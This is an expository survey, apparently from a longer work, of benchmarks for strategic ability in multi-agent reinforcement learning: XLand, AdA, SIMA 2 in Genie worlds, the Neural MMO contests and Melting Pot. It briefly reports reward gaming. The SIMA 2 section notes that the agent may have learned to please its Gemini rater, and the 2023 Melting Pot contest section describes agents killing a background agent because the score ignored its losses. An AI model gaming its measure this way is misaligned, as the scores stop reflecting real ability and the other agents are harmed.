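
DeepMind's figure of more than 10³⁷ two-player games counts only goals, not worlds or co-players. A simple calculation gives a number of that size. There are 212 × 211 × 210 / 6 = 1,565,620 ways to choose three statements for an option. Three options give about that number cubed, or 3.8 × 10¹⁸ goals, and two players give the square of that, or 1.5 × 10³⁷ games. This overcounts by treating the same options in a different order as separate goals, but it also ignores negations, which would multiply the number of goals by 512. Many of the games are copies of one another with the colours swapped. No agent could memorise them all, but the total does not measure how many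 different strategic problems they contain.

### A curriculum that adjusts itself

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before an agent trains on a proposed task, the system has it try the task ten times and compares its results with ten attempts by a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the results meet three conditions:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score. This removes tasks that the agent has already mastered. The threshold might, for example, exclude any task on which the agent exceeds 450 in even one attempt.
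2. The agent usually beats the control by some margin. This removes tasks that are too hard, along with those on which the agent's actions make no difference.
3. The control scores poorly, for example less than 5 on average. This removes tasks that random movement can solve.

POET's filter also rejected problems that were too easy or too hard, but its thresholds stayed fixed throughout a run, whereas XLand's evolve. A population of agents trains in parallel, each with its own thresholds and therefore its own mix of tasks. Every 100 million steps, the system looks for pairs in which one agent does at least as well as the other on three summary scores and is at least 1 percent better overall. It replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and changes the copy's thresholds slightly at random, so thresholds that help agents learn tend to persist.

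Stooke and colleagues trained five such populations, or generations, in sequence. The first generation had only two co-players, one that stood still and one that acted at random. At the end of each generation, the best agent joined the pool of co-players and became a teacher, whose choices the next generation learned to imitate for its first four billion steps. The first two generations trained on a special reward for alternately making the goal true and false, and the last three trained on the ordinary reward. The special reward taught agents to explore, because an agent on the ordinary reward may lose what it has if it disturbs the world. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91 percent of the test tasks, but it was not yet good at many of them.

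As the agents improved, the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although no rule favoured them. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter in a set-up like that of the third generation, the score on the agent's weaker games fell by about 65 percent. Replacing the evolving population with a fixed set of eight agents lowered it by about 20 percent. XLand is therefore a successful curriculum by its own measure, but its success also depends on how good that measure is.

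### How the score works

An agent that earns 300 points may have done brilliantly in one game and badly in another. Dividing by the best achievable score would solve this, but nobody knows the best achievable score for most XLand games. Stooke and colleagues estimate it from the agents they have. For each game g and agent π they calculate

score(π, g) = (worst average reward of π over the known co-players) / (equilibrium value of g among the known agents)

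where the averages run over many worlds. The equilibrium value is the best worst-case reward that any known agent, or any random mixture of them, can guarantee against the known co-players.

The following invented game has two known agents, A and B, and two co-players, X and Y:

| Player | Reward against X | Reward against Y | Worst reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known agent A | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
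| Known agent B | 200 | 600 | 200 | 50% |
| Half A, half B | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| New agent C | 480 | 300 | 300 | 75% |
| New agent D | 460 | 460 | 460 | 115% |

Neither A nor B alone can guarantee more than 200, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an average of 400, which is then counted as 100 percent. An agent from outside the pool can score more than 100 percent, as D does.

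Stooke and colleagues take an agent's scores across all games and record the score at each whole percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. Percentile 0 is the agent's score on its worst game, percentile 10 is a score it reaches or exceeds on nine games in ten, and percentile 50 is its median score. They call one agent better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and strictly higher at one or more.

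They rejected a plain average for two reasons. Games with large achievable rewards would dominate it, and even after dividing each reward by a reference value, an average can hide complete failure on a small group of games. For example, a specialist that scores 100 percent on four games in ten and 0 on the rest averages 40 percent, while a generalist that scores 30 percent on every game averages 30. But at every percentile from 0 to 50, the specialist scores 0 and the generalist 30 percent, so the generalist ranks higher. Stopping at the median makes the measure favor broad ability.

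The worst-case score, the usual choice in game theory, is uninformative if even one game is impossible, because every agent then scores 0 however much it has improved on other games. Percentiles avoid this problem because a few impossible games affect only the lowest percentiles.

The yardstick moves as agents improve. If D joins the known agents in the example, and is no harder to play against than X or Y, the equilibrium value rises from 400 to 460, and agent C's score falls from 75 to 65 percent even though C has not changed. During training, Stooke and colleagues updated the yardstick this way after each generation. For their published results they used a separate test set with fixed co-players and a fixed yardstick, so that scores from different generations were comparable.

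### Results on the test set

The test set combined 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. Random draws almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the generator edited goals step by step until they reached a chosen level of competitiveness. The set therefore evenly covers the range from full cooperation to full competition. Stooke and colleagues kept the test worlds and all the test games, including recoloured copies, out of training.

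These are the results after the second generation and for the final agent:

| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (tasks with any reward at all) | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Score at the median | 79% | 112% |

The final agent scored at least 82 percent of the reference score on 90 percent of the games, and exceeded it by at least 12 percent on half of them. Participation is a much weaker achievement, since it requires a reward on only one of 900 time steps.

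Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5 percent and concluded that even a person could not have solved those tasks. One had an object out of reach because of a rare fault in the physics simulation. The others required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent earned some reward on every other task.

These tasks were impossible because of who the co-players were. People often get others to go somewhere or pick something up by luring, trading or persuading, but these methods don't work on a policy that stands still or follows a fixed habit. By setting the tasks aside, Stooke and colleagues also set aside the games that depend on influencing another player, which is a large part of strategy.

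The hand-made tasks point the same way. Stooke and colleagues designed 42 of them, including capture the flag, king of the hill and several versions of XRPS, and kept them all out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points, which is at least 65 percent of the best possible result because no task can yield more than 900. It scored zero on six tasks. In one, the agent could see a cube but had no direct route to it, and two required it to build a way up or across with objects. The other three required it to lead or herd another player. In the easiest of these, the co-player followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor. The agent could not see the co-player's goal and never experimented to find out how the co-player behaved. After about 30 minutes of further training on this task, it learned to lead the co-player reliably.

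A similar limit appeared in a version of XRPS where the co-player always went for the yellow sphere, so the best response was to pick up the purple one. The fourth-generation agent picked a sphere roughly at random. The final agent noticed what the co-player was holding, stole the yellow sphere and kept it. This earned a reward, but the agent did not look for the purple sphere.

The team also played 13 saved versions of the final agent against one another, in all 169 pairings and on 1,000 worlds per pairing. In hide and seek, later versions were better at both roles and showed no sign of the forgetting that often occurs in self-play. None of them had trained on hide and seek or against the other versions. But all 13 came from one training run, so the results are closer to what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress than to global progress.

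Another of these contests copied Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both lose out if both try to dominate. Two copies of the same version of the agent cooperated more as training went on, whereas later versions tended to dominate early ones. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. An XLand player can earn at most 1 point per time step, so the contest represents the double payoff for dominating as two ways to earn that point. It is unclear how closely this matches the incentives in Chicken, so the result needs some caution.

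### How well the score measures strategy

XLand only partly meets the four requirements, but it comes closer to a strategic measure than the single-agent systems do. Many of its games are competitive, the agent reads each game's rules at the start, and the score accounts for the co-player that gives the agent the most trouble.

An agent trained elsewhere could take the test if it used XLand's controls and could read coded goals, and people can play too. But Stooke and colleagues published scores only for their own agents. The fixed test set should give repeatable scores, but a repeatable ranking is less certain because two agents whose percentile curves cross can't be ranked against each other.

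The order can also depend on DeepMind's choice of known agents. Suppose agent E earns 300 on each of two games, and agent F earns 200 on the first and 450 on the second. With yardsticks of 400 and 500, E's lower score is 60 percent of the yardstick and F's is 50 percent, so E looks more reliable. If the known agents were worse at the first game and its yardstick were 250, F's lower score would be 80 percent and E's would still be 60, so F would look more reliable.

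The co-players are the test's main weakness. One of the seven stands still, one acts at random, and the other five are agents from earlier phases of the project that trained on simpler versions of the games. The final agent's median of 112 percent suggests that this pool is not strong. The agent scored highest on the most competitive games, which Stooke and colleagues read as a sign that their training helps most on the hardest challenges. Another possible explanation is that weak opponents are easiest to outplay where the players' interests conflict most. In cooperative games, the co-player that limits the score is probably one that does nothing useful, so the score may mostly reflect what the agent can do alone.

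The co-players also never learn, so the test doesn't meet the requirement for adaptive opponents. The score is the agent's worst result across seven fixed policies. A rival that adapted to the agent could push it lower, and exploitability measures this weakness. Stooke and colleagues also did not test whether the scores predict results outside XLand. Even the hand-made tasks use the same simulator, objects and relations.

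### AdA: learning the rules during the test

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described the company's next system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which is among those Hughes and colleagues assessed for open-endedness. Its environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules, which change objects when a condition is met. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

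Each task consists of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can learn from failed attempts. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects destroys something the agent needs. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes destroyed what it needed. With more trials, it found the right pair and then collected the objects more quickly. The agent's neural network does not change during the test, so all this learning takes place in its memory.

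AdA's team compared two ways of choosing training tasks. One was XLand's filter, adapted to use a control that does nothing instead of one that acts at random. The other was a version of robust PLR, which keeps the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Both worked much better than drawing tasks at random, and PLR did best, especially when the agent had many trials. The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

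The test used 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, plus 30 single-player and 28 multiplayer tasks made by hand. Each score is the agent's reward in the last trial divided by the reward of a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA improved on more than 80 percent of the single-player test tasks.

People also played the 30 hand-made single-player tasks. Their median score and AdA's both rose with the number of trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply over the first few. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players complained of lag. The Adaptive Agents Team therefore also drew the curves relative to each group's best result, which shows how fast each group learned but not which played better. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these requires using an object as a tool to move another, which is very rare in XLand. AdA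 solved others that people could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

All of AdA's multiplayer tasks were fully cooperative, with the same goal for both players. Two copies of AdA did much better together than one copy did with a partner that acted at random, and in some tasks they learned during the test to divide the work. Two copies can therefore coordinate, but a random partner is a very weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how AdA would do with a capable but unfamiliar partner.

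AdA's test therefore comes closer to meeting the first requirement than XLand's, because people took part. The rankings are probably repeatable, since the team reports little variation between training runs. But the scale depends on a fine-tuned version of the agent under test. The test also covers less strategy than XLand's did in 2021, because no co-player has an opposing goal. A strategic measure needs something in the task to adapt to the agent, but in AdA only the agent adapts. The team did not check whether the scores predict success outside XLand.

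### XLand-MiniGrid: an open version on a grid

Training at this scale is beyond most research groups. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) moved the idea to a simple two-dimensional grid in *XLand-MiniGrid* and released the code. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), a paper on a training dataset built with it, the environment combines XLand's rules and goals with a rewritten version of MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds. The agent sees only part of the grid, moves around, opens doors, and picks up and places objects. Because the simulation runs on graphics processors, it can reach millions of steps per second.

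The most useful part for measurement is a set of benchmarks, each a fixed list of tasks, in some cases millions, that the researchers drew from the generator in advance. Different groups can train and test on the same lists, so the first two requirements are within reach for agents built for the grid. Nikulin and colleagues made the environment for research on meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to adapt quickly to a new task. In their preliminary experiments, the tasks were still challenging for their own baseline agents. The environment keeps XLand's hidden rules but has only one player, so a high score doesn't measure how well an agent competes.

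### Agents in worlds from video models

XLand can vary only what its designers put into the simulator. A world model removes this limit by learning to simulate, using a neural network that predicts what an agent will see next from what it has already seen and done. Google DeepMind's Genie models use this approach to turn a text description or an image into a world that a player can explore. When it presented Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that such a model could let researchers train and evaluate agents in a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds". The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3* describes the same aim for the next model. These are aims, and generating worlds does not by itself test an agent.

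DeepMind has used Genie 3 to test SIMA, its agent for following instructions in 3D worlds. According to The Decoder's news report *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the simulation is not given the agent's goals and responds only to its actions. The report also mentions DeepMind's suggestion that researchers could use such worlds to explore an agent's weaknesses. A model without access to the agent's goals provides procedural rather than adversarial novelty, so researchers would have to search for difficult worlds themselves or build a program to do it.

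The most detailed results come from *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's language model Gemini that the team trained on recordings of people playing commercial video games, and then by reinforcement learning. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team tested it in commercial games it had not trained on and in new worlds made by Genie 3.

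SIMA 2 succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while its predecessor did so at two. People new to the games succeeded on about 19 percent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

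SIMA 2 also improved by itself in the game ASKA. One Gemini model proposed tasks that it judged achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model rated a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the rated attempts. The task setter could use the ratings to concentrate on weak skills, as a regret-based teacher would. When people later gave instructions to the improved agent, it got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour.

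In worlds made by Genie 3, the team trained the agent by the same method in city scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved navigating to a target, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop during training or a red mushroom in the test. Ratings rose on nearly all training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the improved agent beat the original on most held-out tasks.

That is evidence of transfer between generated worlds, but the measure is questionable. Gemini rated the attempts in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rates highly. The team had adjusted the rating instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The progress in ASKA is better evidence because building a shelter does not depend on a rating.

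SIMA 2's way of playing suits the first requirement well, because any agent that can watch a screen and use a keyboard and mouse could enter, with no special sensors or coded goals. Repeatability is harder to judge, since the SIMA Team compared two versions of its own agent in the Genie worlds rather than ranking a range of agents. The remaining requirements are not yet met. The Genie tasks have no rival, and a better rating for finding a mushroom does not predict how an agent will bargain, bluff or compete. SIMA 2 did face enemies in the commercial games, and combat was one of the skills in which it lagged furthest behind people. The team attributes this partly to the quick, precise movements that fighting requires, so those results reflect dexterity as well as strategy.

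## Testing against unfamiliar players: Neural MMO and Melting Pot

XLand's test matched every agent with the same seven fixed co-players, all from DeepMind's own project. Two other projects put more emphasis on who the other players are. In the Neural MMO contests, entrants from many countries submitted agents that played against one another. For Melting Pot, DeepMind trained many co-players only for testing, so that the agents under test always meet unfamiliar players.

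### A survival game for 128 agents

Massively multiplayer online games put large numbers of people in one persistent world, where they gather resources, fight and trade. Joseph Suarez developed Neural MMO, a simplified game of this kind for learning agents, first at OpenAI and then at MIT. The first release, *Neural MMO* (2019), presented it as an environment for studying how agents cooperate, coevolve and form niches. Its aims were closer to those of artificial life research than to those of testing.

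In *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), an algorithm generates a map of grass, forest, stone and water, surrounded by lava, and up to 128 agents enter it one at a time. Each starts with ten units each of food, water and health. It loses one unit of food and one of water at every time step, and loses health once either runs out. Forest provides food but takes time to grow back. Water never runs out, but there are only a few pools. Agents can attack one another in three styles (melee, ranged and magic) and steal food and water from their victims. Skills improve with use, so agents that fight more become better fighters.

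Suarez and colleagues gave each agent a reward of −1 when it died and nothing otherwise. In the first version of Neural MMO, larger populations explored more of the map because agents spread out to avoid competition. When several populations with separate neural networks shared a map, each tended to settle in its own region. This is an autocurriculum, since the presence of rivals alone made exploring worthwhile. But how much of the map a population covers does not show whether its agents would beat those from other populations.

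Later versions moved towards testing. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) added evaluation tools and tasks such as exploring and acquiring skills. Version 1.6, in 2022, introduced professions, equipment and a market. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) let researchers set a separate objective for each agent or team. Three contests used successive versions:

| Contest | Version | Objective | Players on a map in the final stage |
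|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2022 | 1.5 | Four tasks for each team | 16 teams of eight |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 1.6 | Survive and defeat others | 16 teams of eight |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2.0 | A different task for each agent | Nine groups of 14, plus two untrained agents |

### Built-in opponents first, other entrants second

Video-game players call a fight against the game's own characters PvE (player versus environment) and a fight against other people PvP (player versus player). The contests began with PvE, which gave entrants quick feedback against a fixed standard, and then set them against one another in PvP.

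*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the IJCAI contest. Each match took place on a newly generated map and lasted 1,024 time steps. Teams earned points for exploring, foraging, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. Each of these four tasks was worth 4, 10 or 21 points, depending on the hardest level any team member completed, so a perfect score was 84.

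In PvE, an entrant's team played ten matches against 15 built-in teams, and its result was the share of matches it won. There were three stages:

1. The opponents followed simple scripts. Some attacked anyone nearby, some foraged and fled, and some moved at random.
2. The opponents had learned by reinforcement learning, and each acted on its own observations.
3. A single network controlled all eight members of each opposing team and saw what they all saw.

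In PvP, the organisers drew 16 submissions at random for each match, and each submission played about 1,000 matches in the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues did not rank submissions by average score because it depends on which opponents a submission meets. A submission that easily beats weak opponents and loses to strong ones can have about the same average as one that does fairly well against everyone.

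They used TrueSkill instead, a rating system that takes account of the opponents' strength. It describes each player's skill by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, and predicts the chance that player i finishes ahead of player j as

Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² + 2β²) )

β is how much a player's performance varies from match to match, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. After each match, players who finished higher than predicted gain rating and the others lose it. The uncertainties shrink with more matches. If β is 4 and the uncertainties are close to zero, a lead of 5.7 points gives a ratio of about 1 and an 84 percent chance of finishing ahead. TrueSkill uses the whole order of finish, so a team gains something by coming second out of 16.

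Like Elo, TrueSkill rates skill on a single scale, so it cannot represent cycles. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, list both among the ratings that non-transitive results can distort. Chen and colleagues expect a free-for-all among 16 teams to produce many cycles of strategy and counter-strategy.

The contest received 1,679 submissions. Forty-eight teams passed the first PvE stage, and six were convincingly better than the strongest built-in team. Some entrants ranked high in the first or second PvE stage but lost their lead in PvP, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the built-in opponents. That is plausible, since the first-stage scripts were public and entrants could practise against them.

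By contrast, the best five scores in the third PvE stage were close to the best five in the last PvP round. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stage was a useful substitute for PvP, which they could run only once a week. Scores against strong built-in opponents may well be a better guide to PvP results than scores against weak ones, but similar top scores do not show that the two tests ranked entrants in the same order.

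Entrants with similar scores could also play in different ways. Among four that scored near 68.8, one relied mainly on killing other players and another on foraging and equipment. A rival that knew which one it faced would presumably play differently against each. Chen and colleagues released 20 of the submitted policies, both scripted and learned, so later researchers could test against varied opponents.

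### Specialisation and trade

The next contest had no explicit tasks. Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, explain that the earlier tasks and unbalanced combat had limited interesting behaviour. Instead, a team earned 10 points for surviving longest, 6 for coming second and less for lower places, plus half a point for each agent it finished off.

Melee attacks now beat ranged attacks, ranged attacks beat magic, and magic beat melee, with the favoured style doing 1.5 times the normal damage. Agents could train eight skills, collect weapons and armour, and buy or sell items for gold on a shared market. From time step 240, a damaging fog closed in from the edges and forced the survivors together.

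This contest had two PvE stages. The second used three kinds of learned opponents: "reckless" ones that fought with little cooperation, "ruthless" ones that fought as a team, and "cowards" that avoided stronger rivals and picked off others from the edge of the map. Twenty-two entrants won all ten of their matches in the first stage, but only three did so in the second.

The top three in the first stage held their places in PvP, and an entrant called realikun won every stage. Most other rankings kept changing. One entrant did well against the scripts but poorly against both the learned opponents and the other entrants. Liu and colleagues found that hand-written policies worked well early on but were fitted too closely to the PvE opponents. In PvP, the best policies came from reinforcement learning, although one that imitated recorded play finished fifth.

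Their explanation of realikun's success shows how a score depends on the opposing teams. Most entrants played cautiously to protect the 10 points for survival. Realikun attacked more, grew stronger than the cautious teams and could defeat them when the fog made fighting unavoidable. Aggression might have worked less well against equally aggressive teams. But realikun also beat all three types of learned opponents, which suggests that its success did not come only from facing cautious teams.

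When trading, agents kept weapons and healing potions, sold tools they did not need, and usually asked more for higher-level weapons. They sometimes lowered the price of the best tools, apparently because few buyers would pay more. Liu and colleagues call this behaviour human-like. But agents never haggle, because the market is a list of priced items. Gold did not count towards the score, so the contest tested trading only as far as it helped a team survive or fight.

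### Unseen tasks, maps and opponents

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each agent received its own task at the start of an episode, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. Entrants could train on 1,297 tasks, and the test used 63 that were generally harder. Only 2.1 percent of the test tasks matched a training task exactly, although 22.3 percent used the same kind of condition with different details. Entrants could use at most eight hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the contest rewarded efficient training.

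PvE worked differently this time. A submission controlled all 128 agents, so each agent played against copies of itself. The organisers then put the nine best policies together on 256 maps that none had trained on, each controlling 14 agents, and ran 1,800 episodes. The scores are percentages of test tasks completed:

| Entrant | PvE | PvP | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 | 48% |
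| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 | 50% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 | 18% |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 | 20% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 | 24% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 | 7% |

The listed entrants finished in the same order in both stages, but the best policy completed about 50 percent more tasks in PvP. Choe and colleagues explain that a strong policy in PvE competes for food and equipment with 127 copies of itself, while in PvP only 13 of its rivals are copies. PvE also used four maps and PvP used 256, so the opponents may not account for the whole difference. Still, a score of 17 or 25 percent is hard to interpret without a description of the other players, and two laboratories that each tested an agent against its own copies could not safely compare the results.

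Across 86 submissions in PvE, rank by average lifespan also had a correlation of 0.91 with rank by tasks completed, so lifespan accounts statistically for about 83 percent of the variation in rank. A long life gives an agent more time to finish its task, and some tasks, such as acquiring armour, probably help it live longer. The correlation does not separate these effects. But a policy could rank high by foraging well and avoiding trouble, without being good at anticipating rivals.

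By their own accounts, both winners disabled the actions for giving away items and gold. Takeru's team credited much of its improvement to rescaling the network's inputs and rewarding a variety of actions. Yao Feng prevented agents from attacking neutral characters because such fights often got them killed. These are sensible ways to play Neural MMO, but they mostly improve training and survival.

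Repeated evaluations of the same policies gave consistent results, and the top two were so close that the organisers declared a tie. The organisers also retrained the five leading entries from scratch. Four kept their ranks, but Mori's did worse, apparently because of randomness in how training started. The ranking of finished policies is therefore more stable than the ranking of the methods that produced them.

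The contests meet the first of the four requirements for a strategic measure well, because entrants could submit any kind of policy, from a script to a neural network. They largely meet the second for a fixed set of entrants, but the results may change with a different set. Opponents improved during the 2022 contests, as people watched replays and submitted new versions between weekly tournaments, but the policies no longer changed in the final evaluations. The contest reports also include no test of whether a high rank predicts success in any other game.

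### Melting Pot: strangers in a familiar place

Melting Pot, developed by Joel Leibo and other researchers behind the idea of autocurricula, separates the effect of new players from that of a new map. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that making a new test environment takes about as much work as designing a computer game. Changing the co-players also changes the problem, and reinforcement learning can supply new co-players with much less human effort.

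The physical world, including its map and rules, is called the substrate. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a substrate for as long as they like. They then test the group in the same substrate with a background population of agents it has never met. Each combination of substrate and background population is a scenario. The original release had about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 substrates.

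The scenarios differ in how many strangers are present:

- In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their way of living together survives a few newcomers.
- In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adopt local habits.
- In universalisation mode, copies of one focal agent fill every place, which shows what happens if everybody behaves the same way.

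In one visitor scenario from Melting Pot 2.0, players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates the field. Four focal agents prefer red berries but join twelve agents that plant green ones. The focal agents cannot make red dominate, so they do best by going along with the green majority. In Clean Up, another substrate, berries grow only if somebody cleans a river, and each player would rather eat while others clean. One of the background agents cleans only when other players do, so a focal agent has to clean to get its help.

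Leibo and colleagues compare the task to making self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must drive safely in either case. For the same reason, Melting Pot draws focal agents independently from the trained group. A group in which one agent always cleans and another always harvests may fail if the draw produces two harvesters.

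### How Melting Pot scores a group

The basic measure is the average reward of the focal agents, leaving out the background agents. Rewards differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them:

score = (focal reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

The lowest reward usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter", an agent that trains directly on the test scenario with its background agents. If the random agent earns 2, the exploiter 22 and the focal agents 12 on average, the focal agents score (12 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 0.5.

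These reference points do not always work. In some scenarios the exploiter does no better than the random agent, because the background agents are too strong for it to learn from or because a selfish agent cannot succeed alone. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent by staying out of the way of competent cooks. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained group appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. A score close to 1 therefore needs checking against the agents' behaviour.

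### What the scenarios revealed

Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They also trained "prosocial" versions, whose members shared their rewards. In games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays only if others join in, two of the prosocial groups did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but in the test scenarios they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar agents who refused could take advantage of them.

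The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only the prosocial groups learned to do significantly better than random, because somebody has to give up some reward to clean. To do well across the suite, agents would therefore have to cooperate or protect themselves depending on whom they meet. In the universalisation tests, where one policy fills every place, OPRE did badly at a game about running chemical reactions despite doing well in training. This suggests that its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

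The order of the algorithms was less stable. In 2021 V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In 2022 an improved A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. The scenarios and computing set-up had also changed, but Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for the new order was a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and ACB gained in 2022. They warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking. They also found groups of games, including the cooking ones, in which every algorithm stayed close to random play.

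Some studies that use Melting Pot do not test their agents with unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, trained and tested its agents on four of the original games and left out the test scenarios because it focused on cooperation within a group. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) tested its learners with unfamiliar co-players whose policies it had trained beforehand. Both kinds of study report results on Melting Pot, but their scores are not comparable.

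### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that aimed to measure cooperative intelligence, the ability to achieve one's own goals in ways that also benefit others. It used four substrates, including Clean Up and the berry-planting game. Entrants practised on 22 public scenarios before a final test on 51 held-out ones, with 80 episodes for each. They had earlier received scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so the held-out set was not completely fresh.

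Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best algorithm from Melting Pot 2.0. The winner was a set of hand-written policies, one for each substrate. These policies could tell other focal agents from background agents, avoided places where others might attack, and planned routes with an ordinary search algorithm. The developers had improved them by watching how they did and fixing their mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents would have a better chance in games with more complicated rules.

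Teams whose own agents scored high often left the background agents with low rewards. In one recorded case, two focal agents killed the only background agent and divided its territory between them. The scoring formula encourages this because the background agents' losses don't count. The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in others, which the overall average concealed. Trivedi and colleagues recommend ranking teams on each substrate, measuring the effect on all agents, and making the test scenarios less like the practice ones.

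Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the scores reflected. They used labels for the social skills each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept the seven that were associated with lower scores and did not duplicate one another. Their statistical model gives each entry an ability θ for every skill and a base chance ρ of doing well where a skill is not needed. An entry's expected score is found by multiplying one factor per skill, which is θ if the scenario demands the skill and ρ if it does not.

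The following simplified example has three skills, and the only one that varies is reciprocity:

| Entry | Base chance ρ | Reciprocity θ | Scenario that demands reciprocity | Scenario that demands nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41 | 0.9³ = 0.73 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39 | 0.7³ = 0.34 |

Y is much better at reciprocity, but X wins in both scenarios because its base chance is higher. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real results. The higher-ranked entries had higher base chances, while some lower-ranked ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They conclude that the leading teams probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The evidence is limited because some skills appeared in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly.

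Melting Pot meets the first requirement for any method that can produce agents for its games, including hand-written agents. The contest ranking also looks repeatable, because the top teams' margins of error overlap little. Tešić and colleagues could predict an entry's scores on other runs of the same scenarios, but they leave open whether their method works for other tests of social ability.

### Language models as players

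*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) used Melting Pot to test agents controlled by a language model. These agents were the focal population and received the rules in words. Some scenarios varied their instructions, for example by telling them to be cooperative. Another put two of them alongside two reinforcement learning agents that had learned to overharvest and attack.

The organisers of *The Concordia Contest*, held at NeurIPS 2024, presented it as building on the 2023 Melting Pot contest and asked entrants to make language-model agents that cooperate through conversation. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), entrants developed their agents on available scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on held-out ones. An agent had to work out during the interaction what cooperation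 meant in an unfamiliar situation. Text allows agents to make promises and negotiate, which they cannot do in the Melting Pot games.

Language models had a smaller role in Neural MMO. In the 2023 contest, one converted the code of each task into a list of numbers that a much smaller policy network took as input. The reports on the three contests describe no entrant that used a language model to choose its moves.

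### What strangers add to a fresh map

Every stage of the 2022 Neural MMO contests used newly generated maps, so the entrants that did well against the scripts and then did worse in PvP had already coped with unfamiliar terrain. Their weakness appeared only when the opponents changed, and new maps alone would not have exposed it. Melting Pot controls for terrain more tightly, because its agents know the substrate before the test. Its prosocial groups did well in training at Stag Hunt but badly in the test scenarios, and new terrain could not have been the cause.

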